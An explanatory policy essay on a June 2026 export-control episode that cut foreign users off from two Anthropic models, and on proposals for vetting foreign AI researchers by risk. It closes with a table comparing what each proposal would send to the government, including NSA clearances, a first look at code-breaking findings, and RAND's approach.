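In June 2026 the government abruptly shut foreign staff out of two AI models without using clearances. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to release the models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and kept its own foreign employees from using the models. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Khawam and Schnabel recount the episode in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published in July, and argue that labs should vet their own staff according to risk.

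Khawam and Schnabel base their proposal on the technology control plan, a set of procedures that defense and semiconductor companies have used for decades to decide which employees can see export-controlled technology. AI developers would have to adapt the plan because their models can produce controlled information on demand. Companies in other industries log who opens which stored file, but Khawam and Schnabel would have AI labs log employees' prompts and the models' responses instead.

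Most employees would face little more than a check of their immigration status and government watchlists. People who use unreleased models or run tests for weapons risks would be asked about their travel to certain countries and their continuing business or personal ties there. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would get the closest scrutiny, with a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and criteria adapted from SEAD 4. Foreign nationals could pass at any level. This matters because roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated.

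Some people would still need an export license, and the government's policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals to receive weapons-related technical data. A lab might therefore have to exclude Chinese nationals from certain weapons tests, but it could usually let them keep working on its models.

Private vetting is limited because a lab can't search intelligence files. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued about a week before the letter to Anthropic, directs agencies to form partnerships with AI companies, which could include help with vetting. The Just Security article suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation about access. It also suggests that Congress could override parts of a California law that gives employees a right to request a copy of some background reports.

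Letting the government secretly advise labs about researchers would bring back the use of secret evidence at issue in *Greene v. McElroy*, without the hearing that cleared contractors have been able to request since. If a lab removed a researcher from a project on that advice, the researcher might not even learn that the government had given any. Labs that adopt this plan should give employees a way to answer an unfavorable recommendation, perhaps before a reviewer who is allowed to see the evidence.

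### What each proposal would send to the government

| Proposal | About the researcher | About the research | Can the lab or author refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA clearance requirement, 2026 | Finances, travel, foreign ties, reports by cleared colleagues | Nothing by itself | Unclear |
| NSA first look, 2026 | Probably little beyond names | Significant code-breaking findings | Unclear |
| Voluntary review, 1981 | The author's name | The paper | Yes |
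| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Everything a clearance requires, plus the results of monitoring | Potentially everything, if the government ran the project | No, once the government took charge |
| RAND, 2024 | Nothing required | Nothing required, though help with the highest level of security would reveal some of the lab's defenses | Yes |
| Khawam and Schnabel, 2026 | Details of staff whom the lab asks the government to check; résumés in license applications | Descriptions of controlled technology in license applications | Yes for vetting help, no for required licenses |

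Of the NSA's two main proposals, clearances would tell it a great deal about a few people's marriages, debts and holidays, while a first look would let it see what their models had found. If the agency mainly fears being surprised by a broken cipher, a first look would address that and clearances would add little. Anthropic and OpenAI have already shown that companies can report such findings promptly without requiring their cryptographers to hold clearances. If the agency mainly fears theft, vetting the few people who can reach the findings makes more sense than clearing a whole profession, and the labs can start on that without excluding every foreign citizen.
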